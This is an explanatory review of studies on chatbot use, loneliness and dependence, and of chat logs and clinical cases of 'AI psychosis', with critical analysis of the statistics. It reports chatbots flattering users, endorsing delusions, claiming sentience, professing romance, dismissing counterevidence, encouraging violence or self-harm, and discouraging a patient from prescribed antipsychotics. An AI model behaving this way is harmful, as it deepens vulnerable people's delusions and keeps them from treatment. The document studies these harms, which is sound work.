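Participants assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier by the end than those who could choose their topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among participants assigned impersonal topics, dependence rose more steeply with the time spent with the chatbot each day. People may come to need a chatbot for decisions and practical advice, and their chat logs could contain very few signs of emotion.

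Participants' final scores depended far more on their starting scores than on the version they used. For loneliness, the coefficient on the starting score was 0.88. Participants who were already more dependent or had more problematic use did better with the engaging voice than with text. However, the trial first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, when the assigned version might already have affected both.

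The trial also randomly assigned a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Participants given a voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier (0.17) and more dependent (0.16). These coefficients are larger than any in the table, but they come from an exploratory analysis with many comparisons, so another trial would have to confirm them.

### Why time spent proves less than voice or task

Participants chose how long to chat beyond the required five minutes. Those who spent more time chatting were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. Total time correlated only modestly with the change in socialising (−0.22), accounting for about 5% of the variation.

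Chatting may have replaced time with friends, but socialising less may also have led people to chat more, since those who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Adjusting for starting scores accounts for differences before the trial, but not for events during it. If someone's relationship ended in the second week, they might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without either causing the other. The emotional dependence questionnaire measures how much people need the chatbot, so those who enjoy it may both use it more and score higher.

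Average loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Because every participant used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether using ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both.

People randomly assigned the engaging voice spent 11% longer with ChatGPT than those assigned the neutral one, which suggests that a company can increase use by making its chatbot more engaging. But the replies also differed between the two voices, so a difference in outcomes between these groups would not isolate the effect of time.

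Heavy users in this trial also spent relatively little time chatting. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with a maximum of 27.7. A trend fitted to between one and 28 minutes of daily use is not a safe guide to what happens when someone chats for many hours a day, as Allan Brooks reportedly did.

Minutes of use also don't necessarily measure what people mean by dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared young adults' own accounts of AI dependence with existing questionnaires and found that the two matched poorly, particularly on time. On average, participants disagreed with the items meant to measure their dependence.

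### Trials that change how much people use AI

The most direct way to study the effect of using AI assistants is to randomly assign how much people use them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The study ran between May and July 2026. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from a phone.

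Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. These participants also reported more in-person contact (0.18) and more social support (0.10). Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. The team found no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

Most participants used ChatGPT for practical purposes, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. In their comments, some participants described asking relatives for recipes or discussing ideas with colleagues instead of consulting a chatbot. If this kind of contact with other people explains the result, using a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier without leaving affective cues in the log.

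The effect is small enough for other explanations to matter. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the one-day group, and more of them completed the final survey (86% versus 74%). Uneven dropout could explain the entire effect only if the extra people who left the one-day group had improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could explain part of the effect.

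The trial also provides little evidence about emotional reliance. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most dependent users may have refused. Two weeks later, problematic use did not differ significantly between the groups. People who had spent more time per day with AI did not benefit more from stopping, although people who had held their accounts longer did. Zhao and colleagues compared normal use with almost none. Comparing 20 minutes a day with three hours might give a different result.

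*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial with a chatbot-free comparison group. For 21 days, 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. But with 183 people split evenly between two groups, a simple comparison can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. That is four times the effect that giving up AI had on loneliness in the trial that tested it.

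Another study increased emotional use instead of stopping it. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to talk to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi about personal matters for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while a comparison group of 60 used the internet and AI as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points in the active group. This is the change in the average score relative to its starting level, not the share of participants who became attached.

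The instructions may explain much of this increase, because one suggested activity was trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. The active group also rated its assigned chatbot, while the comparison group rated AI in general. Still, the study suggests that people can come to feel attached to a chatbot within five weeks when they set out to use it socially. Ordinary use may not have the same effect, and someone who feels attached to a chatbot may still be able to do without it.

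### Heavy users of companion services

Emotional use is more common on a service built around characters, and harder to separate from entertainment. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Character.AI survey and chat donations mentioned earlier under the study's first title, *The Rise of AI Companions*. In the study, 11.8% of users said companionship was their main reason for using the service, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Asking people why they use a chatbot may therefore miss much of their social use.

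People who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being (a coefficient of 0.27), while those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being (−0.48). The first result appears to contradict the OpenAI trial, but "intensity" here is a different measure from the trial's. It includes emotional connection and how much chatbots were part of a person's routine, as well as time spent, so it may partly capture enthusiasm. In the donated chats, intensity had no significant link with well-being.

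Among people who used the service mainly for companionship, those who used it more intensively or disclosed more about themselves had especially low well-being. Neither pattern was significant when the researchers identified companionship use from users' descriptions. When they identified it from donated chats, the pattern for intensity was still not significant, and they could not test the pattern for disclosure. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that loneliness may have led people to the chatbots, since they surveyed people only once.

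Largely the same team contacted users again about a year later for *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The study had 1,182 participants at the start and 439 at the follow-up, of whom 108 had stopped using the service. Heavier users were more likely to have continued. Those who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than others, which doesn't fit the idea that companionship keeps people coming back.

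People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship a year later and to disclose more to them. Early use did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, but it was linked to it indirectly through chatbot use at the follow-up. People who used chatbots more at that point also spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. The researchers measured all three at the same time, so it is unclear which came first. For example, someone who became depressed in the tenth month might have withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot afterward.

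The heaviest users were also less likely to return for the second survey, and the team could correct only for differences it had measured.

### How earlier disclosures change later replies

If users grow more reliant on a chatbot through repeated conversation, its replies may change too. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model replies differently to the same message depending on what the user revealed before. A language model played the users, which let the researchers control the order and depth of the disclosures. These ranged in depth from public facts, such as a job, through preferences and personal meaning to emotional vulnerability.

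The researchers sent four models matching messages after different conversation histories and compared the replies on 26 measures. The replies differed significantly in 119 of 832 comparisons (14%), most often in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's account of a situation. In one case, a simulated user mentioned focusing on work and climbing. The model praised this as a smart way to manage energy after a conversation that had gradually become more personal, but treated it as a shield against what the user really felt after one that had been emotional throughout.

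More differences appeared when the simulated users disclosed more deeply and for longer, though the experiment can't separate depth from duration. The deepest single disclosure and the order of disclosures had little effect. In another test, the user became emotional and then returned to everyday subjects. Of the 38 differences present at the end of the emotional part, 30 remained four turns later, and the typical difference was 58% of its original size.

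The study included no real users and did not measure loneliness, reliance or belief, so it can't show whether such replies help people or draw them in. But it does show why researchers may need earlier messages to interpret a reply in a log. One simulated user disclosed panic attacks and then spent four turns on schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user later mentioned having to find the rubric for a project, the model advised what to do if searching for it started another panic attack. An annotator that receives only the three preceding messages, like the one Moore and colleagues used, would not see the disclosure that led to this advice.

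## The chat logs of 19 people who reported delusions

A trial in which people chat for five minutes a day is unlikely to include a delusional spiral. Moore and colleagues therefore looked for people who said a chatbot had already harmed them and obtained usable logs from 19.

### The participants and their logs

From September 2025 to January 2026, the team ran an online survey where people could describe what had happened to them and upload their chats. The team advertised the survey on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Journalists also referred some of the people whose stories they had investigated. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI.

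The researchers excluded logs in languages other than English, logs they could not easily process, and logs that did not appear to show delusions as their own codes define them. The last exclusion matters for interpreting results such as the finding that every participant treated the chatbot as sentient, because someone who never wrote anything of the kind was less likely to be included.

The 391,562 messages belong to 4,761 conversations. The median conversation has only 14 messages, but the mean is 82 and the longest has 5,067. One person supplied 31% of all the messages, and the two heaviest users together supplied almost half. Five people supplied only one conversation each.

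Of the 14 people with more than one conversation, 12 had their longest in the first half of their sequence of conversations, and four had it in the first 6%. Someone who looked only at a person's latest conversations could easily miss the most intense period.

Among chats with a recorded model, 81% were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5. GPT-5 also produced sycophantic and delusional messages, but the team had too little data to compare the two models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for chatbots that the team has since built using the logs.

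### What happened to them

The researchers read and summarised each log. Nine participants developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. AI sentience was a main theme for nine participants. Six developed rituals, such as a special greeting to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. Four believed they had supernatural powers, three felt that someone was watching them, and two wanted to report their discoveries to the authorities.

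Several of these chat histories began with ordinary requests. One person asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was discussing physics when the chatbot gave a wrong explanation. The user concluded from it that they had invented a way to see the future and decided to notify space agencies.

One user looked for outside evidence and showed the chatbot articles and comments from people they knew. The chatbot dismissed these, then persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. The code for dismissing counterevidence should capture this behavior, but the test sample had no confirmed examples of it, so the clearest evidence comes from people reading the logs.

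### The 28 codes

Five researchers developed the codes by reading samples of all the logs and the three complete logs they had at the time, and by drawing on clinical rating scales for psychosis. They started with 53 codes and revised the definitions over three rounds of labelling messages and comparing their labels with the LLM's. The final 28 codes cover sycophancy, the relationship between user and chatbot, delusional content, mental health, and harm to oneself or others.

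The team chose codes partly because they were common in these logs, so some high rates were to be expected. The table gives the rates for some codes and shows how many of the messages the LLM flagged in the test sample had the feature according to most human raters.

| Code | Average share of that side's messages | Flagged test messages confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
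| Chatbot uses metaphysical themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or the chat | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot restates the user's points | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
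| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

The code for grand significance is particularly weak. It is meant to identify messages in which a chatbot tells someone that their idea will change the world, so it is one of the codes most relevant to belief reinforcement. But most of the LLM's flags were wrong, and the three human raters never unanimously agreed that a message had the feature. The LLM was also poor at recognising false claims about the chatbot's abilities, and the paper gives inconsistent kappas for this, 0.08 in the text and 0.25 in the detailed results.

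The finding on sentience is more dependable, but the 21.2% covers more than messages in which a chatbot declared itself conscious. The code includes any message in which the chatbot attributes feelings or intentions to itself, so "I love you" counts as well as "I'm self-aware".

The share of messages that endorsed delusions was almost twice as large for chatbots as for users. Chatbots' replies are often longer than users' messages, which gives each one more room for a delusional statement, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the chatbots were leading the users.

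The percentages are averages across participants, so a person with 125 messages counts as much as one with 121,415. The five people who supplied only one conversation each account for over a quarter of the weight in each average but less than 1% of the messages. If they picked their most disturbing conversations, they pushed the averages up.

For romance, by contrast, giving every participant equal weight lowers the rate. The LLM labeled 45,086 chatbot messages as showing romantic interest. If chatbots wrote about half of all the messages, that is roughly 23% of chatbot messages, compared with 9.1% for the average participant. Much of the romance must therefore come from a few people with very long chat histories.

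### Figures that disagree

Moore and colleagues report sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages in the paper's introduction, but in more than 70% in the results. The lower figure is probably right, since they repeat it in their summary of the conference version. Both figures include ordinary encouragement such as "You're on the right track". They also describe restating the user's points as the most common form of sycophancy, but affirmation was far more common.

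The paper gives two counts of the users who expressed romantic interest: all 19 in one place and 15 in another. The 15 people in the detailed results each had at least five such messages, so the other four may have had between one and four. In a history of thousands of messages, one or two could easily have been flagged by mistake, so 15 is the safer number. Romantic attachment was a main theme in only three of the researchers' summaries.

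The claim that more than 45% of all messages show signs of delusion also needs care, because the count includes metaphysical themes, such as astrology and souls, which many people discuss without being deluded. The narrower code for users who endorse a delusion gives 15.5%. Even for this code, a majority of the human annotators rejected a third of the LLM's flags in the test, though they also found two cases the LLM had missed.

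### Replies to declarations of love

Moore and colleagues also looked at the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. They report that in those messages the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express romantic interest and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience. When a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times more likely to claim or imply sentience.

These can't be ratios of probabilities. The chatbot's romantic messages make up at least 11.5% of all messages. The study estimates the usual chance of finding at least one in a group of three as

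1 − (1 − 0.115)³ ≈ 31%

and 7.4 times 31% is more than 100%. The figures must be odds ratios, as the description of the graph indicates. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Starting from 31%, an odds ratio of 7.4 leads to a probability of about 77%, which is 2.5 times as high. If the usual chance was above 31%, the increase was smaller still. By the same calculation, claims of sentience became at most about twice as likely.

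Even this increase may not be a response to what the user had just written. Suppose two users have equally long chat histories. The first user's chatbot expresses love in every reply, whatever the user says, and the second user's never does. If only the first user ever writes "I love you", romantic replies will follow 100% of those declarations, compared with 50% of messages overall. The declarations will appear to double the rate of romantic replies even though they had no effect. Comparing each user's declarations with the same user's other messages would remove this problem. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses a model fitted to the logs to examine who influenced whom.

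### Suicidal and violent messages

One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Two researchers read every user message that the LLM had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 as suicidal and 82 of 133 as violent. Only three participants wrote five or more of the suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more of the violent ones.

After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%. In one of these, a user wanted to kill employees of an AI company, and the chatbot suggested trying to resurrect his "AI girlfriend" before taking revenge.

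One passage of the paper gives 17% as the share of cases in which the chatbot encouraged violence, but the rest of the paper and the summary both give a third. The 17% appears to be the share in which the chatbot discouraged it.

The one-third figure is uncertain because the researchers checked the users' messages by hand but relied on the LLM to label the replies. In the test sample, human raters confirmed only 3 of the 10 messages that the LLM had flagged for facilitating violence, and 3 of the 10 it had flagged for facilitating self-harm. A flag is probably more likely to be correct on a reply to a real threat than on a message picked from anywhere in the logs. A third of 82 is only about 27 cases, so someone could resolve the uncertainty by reading them all.

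### Romantic interest and longer conversations

After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations were also longer, apparently by more than 50%, when the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

For each code, the team fitted a regression to individual messages:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (relative position) + error

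Relative position is the share of the conversation that is over, so it is 0.5 at the halfway point. Raising *e* to the power of β₁ gives the remaining length with the code divided by the remaining length without it. A ratio of 2 means twice as many messages remain when the code is present.

The adjustment for position makes sense at first sight, because a message near the start has more of the conversation ahead of it. But it changes what the regression measures. If a conversation has *N* messages and the relative position is *f*, then

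messages remaining = *N* × (1 − *f*)

Two messages at the same relative position can therefore have different amounts of conversation left only if their conversations differ in total length. So the finding means that romantic messages tend to be in conversations that are more than twice as long. It doesn't show that people kept chatting because the chatbot had just said something romantic.

The regression also can't forecast how long a conversation will be, because it uses each message's relative position, which can't be calculated without knowing the total length. Message 50 could be halfway through a conversation of 100 messages or a twentieth of the way through one of 1,000. A forecast would have to compare conversations that had all reached message 50, using only the messages up to that point.

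The association may arise because affection encourages people to continue, as the team suspects. Affection may also take hundreds of messages to develop, in which case it would appear mainly in long conversations even if it had no effect on their length. The paper's abstract allows for both possibilities, but its conclusion says that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", a causal claim that the regression can't establish.

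Attachment might also make people stay in the same thread without chatting more overall. Participants worried about losing "their" chatbot between sessions, and one repeatedly pasted a message into new conversations to restore its personality. Someone with that worry has a good reason not to start a new conversation. A person who sends 1,000 messages in one thread uses the chatbot as much as someone who spreads them over 50 threads, but is counted in the regression as having far longer conversations.

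Differences between people could produce the association too. Among participants with more than one conversation, median conversation length ranged from 6 to 196 messages, and the regression doesn't include a separate baseline for each person. The standard errors do account for similarity among messages from the same person. But with only 19 people, and much of the romantic content in a few chat histories, a couple of participants could determine the result.

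### The missing comparison group

All the participants reported harm, so the study can't show which features distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones. For example, 65% of the chatbots' messages affirmed the user, but people who spend months writing a novel or learning to code with GPT-4o might be affirmed just as often, in which case affirmation alone wouldn't distinguish the two groups. A useful comparison group would be people who had equally long chat histories with the same models but came to no harm.

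Moore and colleagues say their codes describe what happened to these participants and are not meant to classify conversations as delusional. They recommend using the annotator only to compute broad statistics or select messages for people to review.

The study also has no diagnoses or other clinical outcomes, and only four participants gave their age and gender. Journalists corroborated events in some of the logs, which gives some outside support to what the participants said. Many participants also gave interviews to Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), and Moore and colleagues report that these accounts agree with the logs. But an interview afterward can't reliably establish how firmly someone held a belief before the first message.

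Many of the participants came from a support group, whose members have recognised that something went wrong and want to talk about it. People who still believe in their discoveries have no reason to join such a group or answer a survey about harm. The sample may therefore leave out people who never stopped believing a chatbot's flattery, as well as those who quickly dismissed it.

### Case reports from psychiatrists

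Clinical records can provide some information missing from the logs, including drug use, sleep and psychiatric history. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) uses both clinical records and chat logs to describe a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* calls this probably the first clinically described case of AI psychosis in a peer-reviewed journal.

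She had no history of psychosis or mania. She was taking a prescription stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and had missed 36 hours of sleep when she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother had left behind a digital version of himself. She told it to use "magical realism energy". The chatbot warned that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it listed traces of him online, said tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging and told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." She was in a psychiatric hospital several hours later.

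After her recovery, she stopped the antipsychotic, resumed the stimulant and went back to ChatGPT. Three months later, after more lost sleep, the delusions returned. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found much harder to manipulate, and Pierre and colleagues say the second episode developed largely without encouragement from the chatbot. They conclude from the first set of logs that ChatGPT helped her delusions form, but the relapse suggests that lack of sleep, the stimulant and stopping the antipsychotic may have mattered more than the chatbot.

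In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma a woman experienced delusions of communicating with her dead brother*, the Stanford psychiatrist Akanksha Dadlani, who was not involved in the case, says that a retrospective report can establish only correlation. A single case can't really establish even correlation, because there is nobody to compare the patient with. It can show the order of events, and in this case the encouraging replies came before the hospital admission.

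The order of events is less helpful for identifying the cause in Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours in total over six nights. During this time he had long conversations with GPT-4o and came to believe his brain had been perfected. The chatbot told him, "You have a billion-pound brain". It also advised him to sleep, not to quit his job without a plan and not to publish an unedited recording of his thoughts. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of his illness.

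The chatbot's influence on his treatment is easier to trace, because the transcript shows it discouraging him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug. A chatbot that plays no part in starting a delusion can still do harm by keeping someone from treatment. He improved under a care plan that banned ChatGPT, but he was also taking medication, sleeping and no longer using drugs, so it's unclear how much the ban helped.

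### Searches of psychiatric records

Psychiatrists at Aarhus University searched the notes of 53,974 patients in the Central Denmark Region from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found these words in the notes of 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. Delusions were the largest category, with 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm with six and eating disorders with five. Another 32 patients appeared to use chatbots constructively, for example for company or to learn about their condition.

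Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes mentioning possible harm became more common over time. More patients may have been harmed, or more clinicians may have asked about it. Because nobody questioned patients systematically, the 38 cases can't be used to estimate how common such harm is.

A larger American search, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), started with 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients who had psychosis but used chatbots harmlessly. People may therefore be particularly vulnerable early in a psychotic illness, but the difference could also arise if clinicians ask more about recent habits when they first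 meet a patient.

The researchers sorted the 28 cases by the chatbot's apparent role. In 18, it amplified existing symptoms, and in six it was the subject of the delusion. It seemed to set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases. Most of the patients had received psychiatric treatment before, so the records better support the idea that chatbots worsen existing problems than the idea that they create new ones.

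None of the 28 fell into the category closest to a delusional spiral, in which the chatbot and the patient develop a harmful story together. This is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because the researchers worked from clinicians' notes. A clinician might write that a patient "talks to ChatGPT about his mission" without recording who first suggested the mission or how it grew.

Bergson and colleagues placed 0.013% of patients receiving mental health care in the affected group. They say this converges with OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for psychosis or mania, but the two figures aren't comparable. The hospital counted patients whose clinicians mentioned a chatbot at some point over more than three years, while OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms in a single week, whether or not the chatbot had made them worse.

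## Whether the user's belief or the chatbot's agreement comes first

Chat logs record whether the user or the chatbot first suggested an idea, at least when the idea first came up in the chat. Clinicians' notes rarely include this. Either the user or the chatbot can suggest the idea first. One of the 19 people who reported harm developed a theory after a chatbot made a mistake about physics, while the woman who wanted a digital version of her dead brother raised the idea herself.

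Who raises an idea first may matter less than whether the belief would have grown without the chatbot's agreement, which is harder to determine. One user can mention an idea idly and come to believe it only because the chatbot keeps agreeing. Another can take up a chatbot's idea because they are already becoming ill, and might have found a similar idea elsewhere.

### Old delusions in a new medium

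*AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) argues that people with psychosis have always built delusions out of the media and technology around them. In earlier decades, patients believed that the radio or television was sending them personal messages. Moore and colleagues cite work from 1919 on an "influencing machine" with parts such as invisible wires connected to the patient's bed. In the strongest version of this account, a chatbot gives a delusion its subject and then echoes it, but the person would have become just as ill without the chatbot.

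Carlbring and Andersson don't go that far. They think a chatbot can collude with a delusion more easily than a book or film can, because it replies to the user.

Logs full of agreement don't prove that a chatbot's replies, however appalling, changed the course of an illness. Mehta and colleagues note that an encouraging reply makes a delusion worse only if a different reply would have left the person better off, and that contradicting a delusion is often ineffective.

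Vulnerability and chatbot use may also reinforce each other. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a 2026 review, calls it equally plausible that people with an existing vulnerability are drawn into intensive chatbot use, which then makes their condition worse. The Vanderbilt records are consistent with this but can't confirm it. Bergson and colleagues found that 25 of the 28 patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use had taken psychiatric medication before, but so had 16 of the 17 who used chatbots harmlessly. Nearly all patients in both groups had a psychiatric history, so it doesn't explain who got worse.

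### A delusion shared with a chatbot

In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues propose a feedback loop they call bidirectional belief amplification. Suppose a man suspects that his colleagues are plotting against him and tells a chatbot. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, so the reply may treat his suspicion as reasonable. He takes this fluent, confident answer as independent confirmation and writes back with more certainty. The model generates its next reply partly from that message, which makes further agreement more likely.

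The loop between a user's belief and the chatbot's agreement could affect anyone, but Dohnány and colleagues expect it to be more dangerous for people with psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence. Lonely people may also be at greater risk, because they chat for longer and have fewer friends who might question the belief.

The name comes from psychiatry, where *folie à deux* means a delusion shared by two people. Lasègue and Falret introduced the term in 1877, and *Folie a Deux* lists their three criteria: a more active and intelligent person imposes the delusion on a more passive one, the two live closely together without outside influence, and the delusion is somewhat plausible because it draws on common experiences, hopes and fears.

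*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that these roles don't fit, because the person who passes on the delusion is supposed to be psychotic, which a chatbot can't be, and the user may be much more than a gullible follower. It concludes that the comparison may be "more figurative than accurate". This is a fair criticism of the name, but the proposed loop doesn't require the chatbot to have a mind. Dohnány and colleagues use words like "belief" only as shorthand for a chatbot's ability to play a character who has beliefs.

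Psychiatrists have also revised their original view of shared delusions. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, a review of cases reported from 1993 to 2005, found that the supposedly healthy partner could be very vulnerable to mental illness or already have one. Separating the pair, the usual advice, was often not enough. If the comparison with chatbots holds, taking away the chatbot might not end a user's delusion, and the chatbot could have contributed to it even if the user was already vulnerable.

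Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing a user and another playing a chatbot. The simulated users had different levels of paranoia and discussed a worrying event at work. The chatbot had one of six personas, from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Each side's paranoia increased the other's.

However, both sides of the simulated conversations were language models, and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. The simulation shows that two copies of a model can reinforce each other, but not that a person would respond the same way. The researchers call many aspects of their proposal speculative. *Characterizing the spiral*, a later review of the literature, also presents its "amplification spiral" as a hypothesis.

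### Predicting one side's messages from the other's

The most direct test would be to randomly assign people who are developing delusions to chatbots that agree or disagree with them. Mehta and colleagues consider this unethical, so they looked for evidence in the order of messages in the same 19 chat histories that Moore and colleagues used.

Their approach builds on Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if the past of the first improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. For example, whether a user endorsed a delusion in recent messages helps predict whether the next message will endorse one. If adding the chatbot's recent replies improves that prediction, the replies Granger-cause the user's messages.

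Despite its name, this test doesn't prove causation. Barometer readings can improve a forecast based only on past rain, but changing the reading wouldn't make it rain. Failing the test can be evidence against a causal claim, because a cause should normally help predict its effect, but passing it leaves other explanations open.

### The model and its four pathways

Mehta and colleagues represented each chat history as two series of yes-or-no labels, one for the user's messages and one for the chatbot's. An LLM had labeled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion. It marked 27,677 user messages (15.3%) and 59,822 chatbot messages (28.6%) as doing so.

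The model has four pathways of influence: from chatbot to user, from user to chatbot, from the user's earlier messages to the user's later ones, and from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones. It predicts log-odds, which are the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. With H for the human user and C for the chatbot, the two equations are

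log-odds that a user message endorses a delusion = α(H) + β(CH) × *z*(CH) + β(HH) × *z*(HH)

log-odds that a chatbot message endorses a delusion = α(C) + β(HC) × *z*(HC) + β(CC) × *z*(CC)

The first letter in each pair is the source of the influence and the second is the speaker it affects, so CH means chatbot to user. The baseline α gives the log-odds when there is no influence from earlier messages. The coefficient β says how strongly a pathway acts, and *z* is the influence that has built up along it. For each pathway, the model updates *z* every time the affected speaker sends a message:

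*z*ₜ = *e*^(−λ) × (*z*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ)

Here *t* numbers the affected speaker's messages. The input *u*ₜ is the number of delusional messages from the source since the affected speaker's previous message. On the two self-influence pathways, it is 1 if the speaker's own previous message endorsed a delusion and 0 if it didn't. The decay rate λ sets how quickly the influence fades. Each message multiplies what is left by *e*^(−λ), so after *k* messages a fraction *e*^(−λ*k*) remains. Setting that fraction to one half and solving for *k* gives the half-life:

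half-life = ln 2 / λ

λ is 0.27 for the chatbot's influence on itself, so the influence falls to 76% of its previous level with each chatbot message and halves after about 2.6 messages (2.52 using the unrounded rate). If the chatbot endorses another delusion before the first effect has faded, the two effects add up.

Every *z* starts at zero in each new conversation. The baselines and coefficients vary from person to person, but all 19 people share one decay rate for each pathway, and a few very long histories may largely determine that rate.

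### The test against a one-way model

Mehta and colleagues compared this model with a smaller one in which delusional user messages still make delusional replies more likely, but the replies have no effect on the user.

The comparison uses each model's likelihood, the probability it assigns to the observed labels. The log-likelihood was −128,698.67 for the full model and −130,192.91 for the one-way model. Twice the difference is the likelihood-ratio statistic, about 2,988. Leaving out the pathway removes three parameters (its average strength, how much that strength varies between people, and its decay rate), so the test has three degrees of freedom. If the pathway had no effect, a statistic above 16 would occur in only about 1 in 1,000 tests.

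The evidence that the chatbots' messages help to predict the users' messages is overwhelming, but the improvement in prediction is small. The statistic grows with the amount of data, and there were 180,921 user messages. On average, knowing what the chatbot wrote raises the probability that the model gives to a message's correct label by less than 1%.

### How strong the influences are and how long they last

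The table gives the team's average estimates. The columns for the next message and for all later messages are derived from the equations and given in log-odds. The last column gives the average influence that had built up along each pathway at any point in the logs.

| Influence | β | λ | Half-life (messages) | Effect on the next message | Total over all later messages | Average in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
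| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.61 | 0.24 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.00 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.03 | 1.09 |

The equation applies one step of decay to the coefficient of 5.68 before the chatbot's next reply, which leaves 5.68 × *e*^(−1.51), or 1.25. This multiplies the odds of a delusional reply by 3.5, whereas the full coefficient would multiply them by almost 300. For a typical participant, the chance that the next reply endorses a delusion rises from 7% to 21%. When the chatbot endorses a delusion, the chance that the user's next message does so rises from 5% to 8%.

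The user's influence on the chatbot starts out stronger but fades faster:

| Messages later | User to chatbot | Chatbot to user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the coefficient β) | 5.68 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

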